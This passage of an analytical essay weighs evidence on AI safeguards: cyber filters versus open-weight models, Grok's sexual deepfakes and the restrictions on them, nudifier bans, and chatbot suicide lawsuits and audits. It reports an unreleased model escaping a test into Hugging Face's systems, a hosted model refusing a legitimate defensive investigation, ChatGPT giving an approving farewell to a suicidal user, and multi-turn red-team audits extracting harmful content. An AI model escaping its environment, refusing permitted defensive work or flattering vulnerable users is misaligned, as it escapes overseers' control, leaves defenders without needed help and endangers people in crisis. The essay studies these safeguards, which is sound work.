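The gap in overall ability is smaller. Epoch AI put it at four months in May. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated a gap of about three months between the best open model and the best closed ones available to the public. The cybersecurity gap is the relevant one for a cyber filter, and people who quote the overall figure make such filters look less useful than they are. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks,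 found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities.

A filter can remain useful for longer than the six-month gap between leading and open models. If leading companies keep releasing stronger models and open ones stay six months behind, people who can use only open models will always be working with the abilities of half a year earlier. For example, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC announced that two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which has no planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". If the lag stays at six or seven months, open models will reach that level around the middle of 2027. Until then, filters on the leading models could matter a good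 deal for attacks on well-defended targets, though they would still do little about attacks on neglected ones.

### Safeguards inside an open-weight model

Attackers would have fewer places to go if developers of open models built in safeguards that lasted, but most of the usual safeguards don't last once the weights are published. Classifiers, monitoring and bans work only while the company controls access to the model, and publishing the weights ends that control. Trained refusals stay in the downloaded file, but AISI says people who have the weights can often easily reverse them.

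Some developers have made little effort to safeguard their models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open models.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, so that the model would know less about hacking. The Next Web reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026).

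The removal doubled the model's failure rate, to 19% of tasks from the 9.5% it would have been, but the model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. The removal cut Moonshot's gain over one generation from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. The effect was probably this small because hacking draws heavily on general skill with software. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it and try one approach after another can do much of an attacker's work without having studied attacks, and no company would want to remove those skills from a model it sells to programmers.

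A filter on a hosted model can do much more. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's classifiers kept the model from making any progress on hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. Anthropic can also lift the filter for a hospital's security team while keeping it for everyone else. Moonshot's change weakens the model for both attackers and defenders.

Moonshot's method has the advantage that every copy of the model lacks the missing knowledge. Someone could put it back with further training, but that takes more work than downloading the model and might deter casual users. The method will not accomplish much while other developers publish equally strong models with nothing removed. Attackers can switch between open models too, and GLM-5.3 is free to download.

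Companies also cannot easily withdraw what they have published. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives figures for Artex, an open-source program for testing network security that attackers began to abuse within weeks of its release in July. Artex disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Of the 8,427 Artex control panels found visible on the internet up to 24 November, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after 8 October. Some of these panels belong to researchers and professional testers. Artex is a harness rather than a model, but people can copy model weights in the same way.

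### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders. A filter on a leading model can delay attackers' access to its abilities, but how much that helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

In an invented example, a new model can find 6,000 serious flaws in widely used software. For a while, only defenders can use it without filters. Then an open model matches it, and attackers can find whatever flaws remain. The table shows how many flaws defenders have fixed by then.

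| Flaws fixed per month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 300 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

Defenders gain as much from working twice as fast as from twice the delay, because three months at 1,000 fixes a month and six months at 500 both fix 3,000 flaws. If each remaining flaw would cause $50,000 of damage on average, a month of delay saves $25 million at 500 fixes a month but only $2.5 million at 50. Delay also has some value even if nobody fixes anything, because it prevents the attacks that would have happened in those months.

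Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the closest thing to a real test. The news site Techzine reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in one month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

Anthropic also had the model scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it found 23,019 suspected flaws. According to Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), independent security firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of Firefox.

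Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, noted that early on, almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them, and complained that Anthropic had not published details.

Disclosure practice partly explains why there were few patches and few details after a month. Anthropic points out that people who find a flaw conventionally wait 90 days before disclosing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Anthropic also said that the bottleneck was the human capacity to check reports and to write and install patches. That explanation makes sense, but it supports Schneier's main point. With so many flaws waiting for a person to deal with them, the project was closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one.

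Patching sped up later. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had received more than 1,000 fixes in a month. Horne credited AI in general, and nobody knows how many of these fixes would have been made without Glasswing, or how many of the flaws attackers would have found first. If Schneier is right that other models are just as good, defenders gained from using AI but not from withholding Mythos from everyone else.

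Faster patching creates two problems. Updates sometimes break things, and Johnson reports that the rush to patch flaws found by AI appears to have partly caused outages in the US this autumn. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each, before the updates reached users. Defenders therefore cannot count a flaw as fixed until people have installed the patch.

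The autumn attacks suggest that defenders should spend much of the time they have on simpler work. Glasswing looks for flaws that nobody knew about, but the NCSC says attackers were using old ones. A hospital with an unpatched server from 2023 would gain a lot from updating it or taking it off the internet, but nothing from Cloudflare finding a new flaw this year. Publicly available models can help with some of this work. The UK Government, for instance, held weekly sessions in which its teams used leading models to look for flaws in their own public code.

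### Whether filters slow defenders more than attackers

Defenders need good tools to use the extra time, and many complain that the filters block their access to them. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argued that security teams face a "safety penalty" whenever a hosted model refuses to analyse malicious software or explain an attack. Attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

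Talos's main example is an accident at OpenAI in July, when an unreleased model broke out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face asked its usual hosted model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2 and finished the work, but lost time. Talos argues that most organisations could not have switched so quickly, and recommends that they run their own models, or at least keep an unrestricted one in reserve.

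Cisco sells security products and data-centre equipment, so it stands to gain if companies take this advice. Talos gives no figures for how often models refuse defensive work, and advises security teams to start counting refusals. It also gives no evidence for its claim that state-backed hackers moved to open models after companies banned them. The complaint may still be right. About 100 security leaders said much the same in June about the temporary withdrawal of Fable, and Hugging Face's experience is the kind of case in which a false positive can hurt third parties.

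But the example also shows that an open model was good enough for a defender in an emergency. For a security team with some money and expertise, the burden is therefore setting one up in advance. That burden is heaviest for small organisations without that expertise, which are often the ones with neglected networks.

Removing the filters would not put attackers and defenders on equal terms. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon thinks ideas for autonomous defence are still too immature to rely on. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that runs an autonomous agent on its own network could accidentally shut down a ward.

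Anthropic's answer to the complaint is to give defenders the unfiltered model first. Glasswing's partners got Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted on the same day the public got Fable 5 with its safeguards on. The fifty or so partners are a tiny fraction of the organisations that need protection, but some of them maintain software that millions of others use, so one fix can protect many people who never had access to the model. This does not help a security team without access that has to investigate a break-in tonight. To help such teams, Anthropic would have to admit far more defenders before they have an emergency.

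The disagreement depends on whether attackers can find the same flaws without the filtered model. Suppose, for illustration, that filters slow defenders from 500 fixes a month to 400. If the filters keep attackers from finding those flaws for six months, defenders fix 2,400 of them in time, compared with none if attackers had the model from the first day. If attackers can already find the flaws with an open model, the filters gain defenders no time, and after six months 600 flaws remain open that defenders would otherwise have fixed.

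## Sexual deepfakes: what changed when safeguards were added

Sexual deepfakes are realistic AI-made images of real people naked or in sexual situations. Because they are common and often public, the effect of safeguards on them is easier to study than the effect on cybercrime, where nobody knows how many criminals gave up in the autumn of 2026 because a filter stopped them. In January 2026 the social network X restricted a chatbot that had produced millions of sexualised images, and several groups of researchers counted images before or after the change. These images hurt someone other than the user, so objections about paternalism don't apply, and the main question is whether the safeguards worked.

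### The surge on X

X users can use Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by mentioning it in a reply. From December 2025 they could ask it to alter a photograph in the thread, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini. Another asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss. She reported the images to X and never got a response.

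Interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

Estimates of how many were sexualised vary. The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images, or 65%, as sexualised. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH applied that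 share to a total of 4.6 million images and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised.

A random sample of that size would rarely be off by more than one percentage point by chance. The estimates differ mainly because CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves, so its estimate of 3 million isn't a count of victims. But the sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests a total of more than 23,000, and consent could not make any of those acceptable.

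### After the restrictions

On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users. On 14 January, X said it had also stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The European non-profit AI Forensics has published the only figures from both before and after X began to act. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) used a Google Gemini model to label 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and found that 53% showed someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January.

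Later in the winter, a team at Delft University of Technology collected 2 million public conversations with Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) analysed 50,041 of them in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as possible abuse, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

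| Source | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | Images of anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | Images of anyone in revealing clothing, a sexual position or suggestive fluid | 65% |
| The Times | 31 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Images of anyone in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb – 27 Mar | Conversations where a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

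Only the two AI Forensics figures in this table measure the same thing, so the table doesn't show that abuse fell from 65% to 3%. If a woman posts a photo of herself in a bikini and asks Grok for a bluer sky, Bouchaud and CCDH would count the result, but Fontana and colleagues would not, because she didn't ask for anything intimate. If a man asks Grok to enlarge a clothed colleague's breasts, Fontana and colleagues would count it, but Bouchaud would not. Fontana and colleagues also had no comparable data from before the restrictions, and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell.

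Shares also don't measure volume. Suppose Grok made 500,000 images a day at the peak, half of them showing minimal attire, then returned to its earlier level of about 35,000 a day, with a tenth showing minimal attire. The daily number of such images would fall from 250,000 to 3,500, or by nearly 99%, although the share fell by only 80%. Conger and colleagues say the payment rule cut the number of images significantly, but they give no daily total for the weeks after it.

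### Whether the safeguards caused the fall

Other things changed in those two weeks. The surge had started with a joke, and online crazes usually fade. Users might also have been deterred by the investigations that several governments had opened, or by Musk's warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The payment rule also changed who could request images, and paying users may want different images from everyone else.

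AI Forensics took its second measurement on 13–14 January, before the clothing rule or just as it came in. That rule therefore can't have caused the fall unless X had started applying it before announcing it. The payment rule, or changes X didn't announce, may have contributed more.

The best evidence that the safeguards had an effect is how Grok responded to requests. Conger and colleagues found that after the clothing rule, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. People were still asking but usually didn't get what they asked for, which a fading craze would not explain.

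Grok's separate app and website offer a rough comparison because the restrictions on X did not apply to them. AI Forensics found that users there could still make far more explicit images than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content the group analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. Demand had clearly not disappeared, but without figures from before the restrictions, nobody can tell how much of this activity had moved there from X.

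Even if some of the image-making did move to the app, the restrictions may still have reduced harm. An image made in the app does not automatically appear under a woman's photograph, where her friends and followers will see it. Its maker has to post it somewhere, and some won't bother. But a more explicit image may do more damage if its maker shares it.

The restrictions probably caused much of the fall on X, though nobody can say how much, and they certainly left gaps. Of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 60% involved requests for more revealing clothing, 54% for a sexualised outfit, and 42% for removing clothes or increasing nudity, with some cases falling into several categories. One user asked Grok to make a dress transparent red. A filter that looks only for explicit words would miss that request, so Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the photograph, the request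 and the result together before Grok posts anything.

Account bans might also have helped. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, of whom 170 made more than one such request and accounted for 56% of the total. If X had banned each of these 170 users after their first case, and none had returned, about 690 cases, or 45%, would not have happened. A filter would probably have affected few people editing pictures of themselves, since one that blocked exactly those 1,526 cases would have turned away at most 57 such people. A real filter would also block some innocent requests that the study did not count.

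### Why an available substitute may go unused

Websites and apps that undress people in photographs, known as nudifiers, existed long before the surge. If the availability of such tools were all that mattered, neither Grok nor the restrictions on it would have made much difference.

The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours on 5–6 January. According to The Star, she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, while the other top five websites for such content averaged 79. If 79 is the average for each site, the five together produced 395 an hour, about a seventeenth of Grok's output.

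That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because people can use a nudifier without publishing the result. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the top nudifiers received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, or about 13,000 an hour. If one visit in ten produced an image, the sites would have made 1,300 images an hour. If half did, they would have matched Grok's rate. Oh's figures are therefore good evidence about the images people could see, but weaker evidence about how many images people made.

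Even so, some people who had not used nudifiers would make a sexual deepfake if it were easy enough. Fontana and colleagues describe how X made this easier. Someone who wanted a sexual deepfake used to have to find a tool, upload a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere. On X, one reply did all of this, and at first it was free. A restriction that brings back the extra steps can stop people who would act on impulse but not search for a nudifier. There may be many such people, since about 670 of the users in the Delft sample had only one confirmed case, though some of those users probably made other images that the sample missed.

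More determined people may well switch to nudifiers. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten leading nudifiers drew over 38 million visits in October 2026, nearly four times Indicator's figure for a year earlier. We would expect a rise like this if many people blocked on X had switched, although the two lists may include different sites, and nudifiers may have grown for reasons unrelated to Grok.

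### When a law passed and a large site closed

Forums where people share and request sexual deepfakes attract a more committed group. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three of these forums around two events in the spring of 2025.

The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and President Trump, who had already said he would sign it, did so on 19 May. The US law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. A week after the House vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying a critical service provider had cut it off.

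Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used synthetic controls. They compared each forum section that contained deepfakes with a weighted mix of the same forum's other pornographic sections. The mix closely matched the deepfake section's weekly activity from November 2024 until the events, and the researchers measured the gap between the two from then until the end of September 2025.

To see whether chance could explain a gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the events had affected that section instead. They then ranked the deepfake section against the others by how sharply each had departed from its earlier pattern, with the sharpest departure first.

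| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Activity rose clearly in three of the five sections and did not change significantly in the other two. The evidence from 4chan, an anonymous message board, is the weakest of the three, since any one of ten sections has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. They conclude that the two events moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it.

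The study is good evidence that the events did not cause a large fall on these forums, but weaker evidence that they caused the rise. The events came only a week apart, so nobody can separate their effects. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan was offline for much of April.

Movement from MrDeepfakes can't easily explain the size of the rise either. That site received 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become several times busier towards the end, most of those posts must have had another source. One possibility is that AI image tools got better and cheaper during 2025, which would increase deepfakes without increasing other pornography. A synthetic control built from other pornography could not correct for that.

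More posts do not always mean more images, especially on a board where people make requests. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied a different 4chan board in the second half of 2025 and found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for a deepfake got one in reply. The software used in the study may have missed some answers, but most people who asked for a deepfake seem not to have received one. A rise in requests could even mean that people were finding it harder to get images elsewhere.

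Most importantly, the study ended before the Act was in full operation. Platforms' duty to remove images began almost eight months later, on 19 May 2026, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence that the forums were removing anything. The criminal penalties already applied, but the users Medeiros and colleagues observed knew about the law and weren't worried. One asked whether anyone had been arrested, and another answered no.

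The forum results are therefore compatible with what happened on X, where the restrictions changed what a popular tool would do for anyone who asked. On the forums, a law nominally changed the risk, and one site went offline while similar sites stayed open.

Medeiros and colleagues also describe two suppliers that changed their own services. In May 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image-making models, removed models that imitated real people. Two months later, mentions of deepfake tools on 4chan rose briefly, which suggests that some of the sharing had moved there. But one user complained that people now had to make their own private models, and that he couldn't find the ones he wanted. In October, a nudifier changed its terms so that it could cancel the free credits it gave users for recruiting others, and promotion of it on Reddit fell sharply. Some users switched to rivals. We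 don't know whether people made fewer images overall in either case, but both changes made the activity less convenient or less rewarding.

### The EU ban and how to measure its effect

On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned nudifiers. The ban covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A system can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards, such as trained refusals, classifiers and abuse detection, so the law in effect makes safeguards like those on X compulsory.

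The first results were poor. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) describes an audit by Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis, who found that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed some of her clothes, and six undressed her completely for free. The only barrier was a box that users ticked to say they had consent. The audit took place in the first days of the ban, so it mainly shows that the sites hadn't prepared for it and can't show what will happen once regulators begin to fine companies or block sites.

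One way to estimate the ban's effect is to compare visits to the sites from the EU with visits from elsewhere. Of the 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million came from the EU and about 32 million from elsewhere. Suppose that a year later EU visits have fallen to 3 million and visits from elsewhere by 10%, to 28.8 million. Without the ban, EU visits would presumably have fallen by 10% too, to 5.4 million, so the ban's estimated effect is 2.4 million fewer visits a month.

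VPNs could distort this estimate, as they did in the research on age checks for pornography. If a million of the visits that seem to come from outside the EU come from Europeans using VPNs, the true effect is only about 1.2 million. Britain would also be a poor comparison because it plans its own ban. Researchers should use figures from before June, when the European Parliament approved the rules, because some sites may have changed their behaviour in advance.

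Visits could also fall because people have moved to tools without a well-known website, such as the small user-built AI apps on Hugging Face. AI Forensics found that only 3% of the apps it audited there checked their own output, according to The Next Web. Auditors could submit the same artificial picture every month to the leading nudifiers, new ones, and a sample of the Hugging Face apps. That would show how easily a European can still make a deepfake, though not how many people do.

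Researchers have to look at victims to find out whether fewer people are harmed. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that regulators should judge success by prevention, not by the number of images taken down. They searched 200 websites for members of the European Parliament and found 46 women (about one in six of the female members) and four men who were depicted in, or associated with, sexual deepfakes.

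Repeating the search each year would be useful, but the headline figure includes much more than deepfakes. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that linked to a nudifier beside their portrait or biography, and many of the rest had only traces in search results. Such traces can last. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), an audit of national parliaments, still found 47 search records from one site more than a month after the authorities had seized it. The total could therefore stay high after the abuse had fallen, and the eight confirmed cases are too few to show anything but a large change.

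Shultz also found that politicians in countries with deepfake laws were no less exposed than politicians elsewhere, and blames weak enforcement. That is plausible, but the comparison is poor evidence of whether the laws work, because someone abroad may have made the images and countries with a worse problem may have passed laws sooner.

A better measure would be an anonymous survey asking a random sample of teenagers and adults, inside and outside the EU, whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of them in the past year. The survey would need to be large. If 2% of teenagers said yes before the ban and 1% a year later, surveying 1,000 teenagers each time would show a fall from 20 victims to 10, which could easily be chance. Surveying 10,000 each time would show a fall from 200 to 100, which is very unlikely to be chance. The survey would miss victims who never learn that an image exists,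 but unlike police reports, its results would not rise merely because the new law encouraged more people to complain.

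## Suicide, dependence and teenagers: protecting users from themselves

When a chatbot withholds a suicide method or breaks off a romantic conversation, it restricts the same person the company wants to protect, whereas a block on sexual deepfakes protects someone other than the user. Such safeguards are therefore paternalistic in the strict sense, and their defenders have to show that they help the users they restrict and explain why a company may decide for those users.

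### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, and of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Some people belong to more than one group, so the percentages can't be added up.

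These figures describe conversations, not injuries, and they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. The system that detects these conversations also makes mistakes. OpenAI compares it to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the 1.2 million people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so seven out of eight people who got a crisis message would not need one. An unneeded message does little damage if it is a phone number below a normal answer, but much more if it ends the conversation.

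### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). His parents also say it isolated him from the people he loved (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of designing a defective product and failing to warn people about it.

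OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. Both sides could be partly right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous advice in another. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can fail in long conversations and that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is.

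Many of the cases involve adults. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), from the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists five wrongful-death claims, over people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Protections limited to minors would have covered only two of them. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's approving farewell to the 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin, after he indicated that it was time to end his life.

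By July 2026 there were about two dozen such lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Thirteen more complaints against OpenAI followed in two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of saying its products were safe when they were not. A state might be able to prove this without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

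One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental illness and that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. If that is right, a filter for explicit talk of suicide could have missed most of what went wrong.

None of this has been proved yet, and Swift said the litigation could last for years. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

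Lawsuits also can't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. At the worldwide rate of roughly 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of every 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A chatbot that raised or lowered that number by 1% would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year. In either case there would be tragic conversations to sue over, while people whom the chatbot had helped would have no reason to sue.

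### What companies do to protect users

Companies use several safeguards, and some US states now require certain ones. The table lists the evidence needed to tell whether each one helps.

| Safeguard | What it does | What would show that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis message | Gives a helpline number or urges the user to contact someone | More people get help, and fewer hurt themselves |
| Refusal | Withholds methods and encouragement | Fewer attempts, including among people who look elsewhere |
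| Rerouting | Passes a worrying conversation to a more careful model | Users do better than they would have with the first model |
| Parental controls | Let parents limit features or receive an alert | Parents act in time, and teenagers don't just open another account |
| Age prediction | Gives users who seem under 18 a stricter version | Less harm to teenagers, at a tolerable cost to misjudged adults |
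| Limits on companion bots | Remind users to take breaks, block romantic talk or exclude minors | Less dependence without more loneliness |

In September 2025, OpenAI began using its reasoning models to handle some conversations that showed acute distress, because it says these models apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). The fallback on Claude Fable 5 did the reverse, sending flagged requests to a weaker model. OpenAI also planned to let people name a trusted contact. If an adult chooses a contact while well and knows when the company will alert that contact, the adult has consented in advance, so the alert would not be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition.

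Character.AI went further than most companies in November 2025, when it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

### Whether chatbots answer better than before

OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut the rate of answers that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. It doesn't give the rate itself, so readers can't tell how many bad answers remained. In a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, an automated grader found that 9% of the new model's answers broke the guidelines, compared with 23% for the previous version. That is a large improvement, but ordinary conversations are easier than these, so the 9% is not an estimate of the failure rate for the 1.2 million people.

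In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University held 420 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. In each, they tried over several messages to extract content that a Canadian bill treats as harmful, including material that could lead a child to self-harm. About 35% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate was 67% on Gemini's public app, 38% on ChatGPT's, 5% on Meta AI's, and 2% on the Claude model that developers can connect to their own software.

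The self-harm results are alarming but rest on few attempts. In 2 of 6 attempts, Gemini's app gave dangerous details about an overdose in a case file on a fictional 14-year-old. Claude refused every time, and Meta AI's filter cut the exchange off. Two in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%, and the difference between two and none could easily be chance. The gap between Gemini and Meta AI across all the types of harm is much too large to be chance.

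The audit did not measure how often chatbots refuse harmless questions, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Meta AI did very well with a filter that Steel and colleagues call blunt. They justify measuring only harmful answers by arguing that overcautious chatbots lose users to rivals, while no similar pressure pushes companies towards safety, because the person harmed is rarely a lost customer. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits, which give it a financial reason to refuse too much. Competition also works poorly for people in crisis, who may give up instead of trying another chatbot when one turns them away.

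Chatbots can also do harm by being too agreeable. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated user had an aim, such as getting approval for a risky plan. The team ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another AI model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

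Newer models usually scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.0, followed by GPT-5 with 3.0. Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, so the team repeated the Claude Sonnet 4.5 test with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's average rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that favouritism did not explain Claude's lead. But they compared the new score with scores that Claude had given the other models, so the models were not all tested in the same way. All the chatbots are also more than a year old.

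Two other findings are more useful for designing safeguards. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, and the risk was highest when ordinary kindness reinforced the user's particular problem. Enthusiasm about a new business plan, for example, can be dangerous for someone with mania who has stopped sleeping and wants to hear that the plan is brilliant. A filter for forbidden subjects would not flag that conversation.

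Experts often disagree about what a good reply looks like. When 27 clinicians rated some of the exchanges, the correlation between two clinicians' scores was only 0.41, slightly lower than the 0.49 between a clinician and the AI judge. OpenAI's experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A chatbot trained to satisfy one group of experts may therefore give replies that other experts would criticise.

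Real conversations show how chatbots behave when nobody is trying to make them fail. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 47,000 messages between people and Character.AI, Replika (a companion app) or OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They sorted users' messages into five states, such as inner distress, and chatbots' replies into seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. They then used a statistical model to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to a user in a given state.

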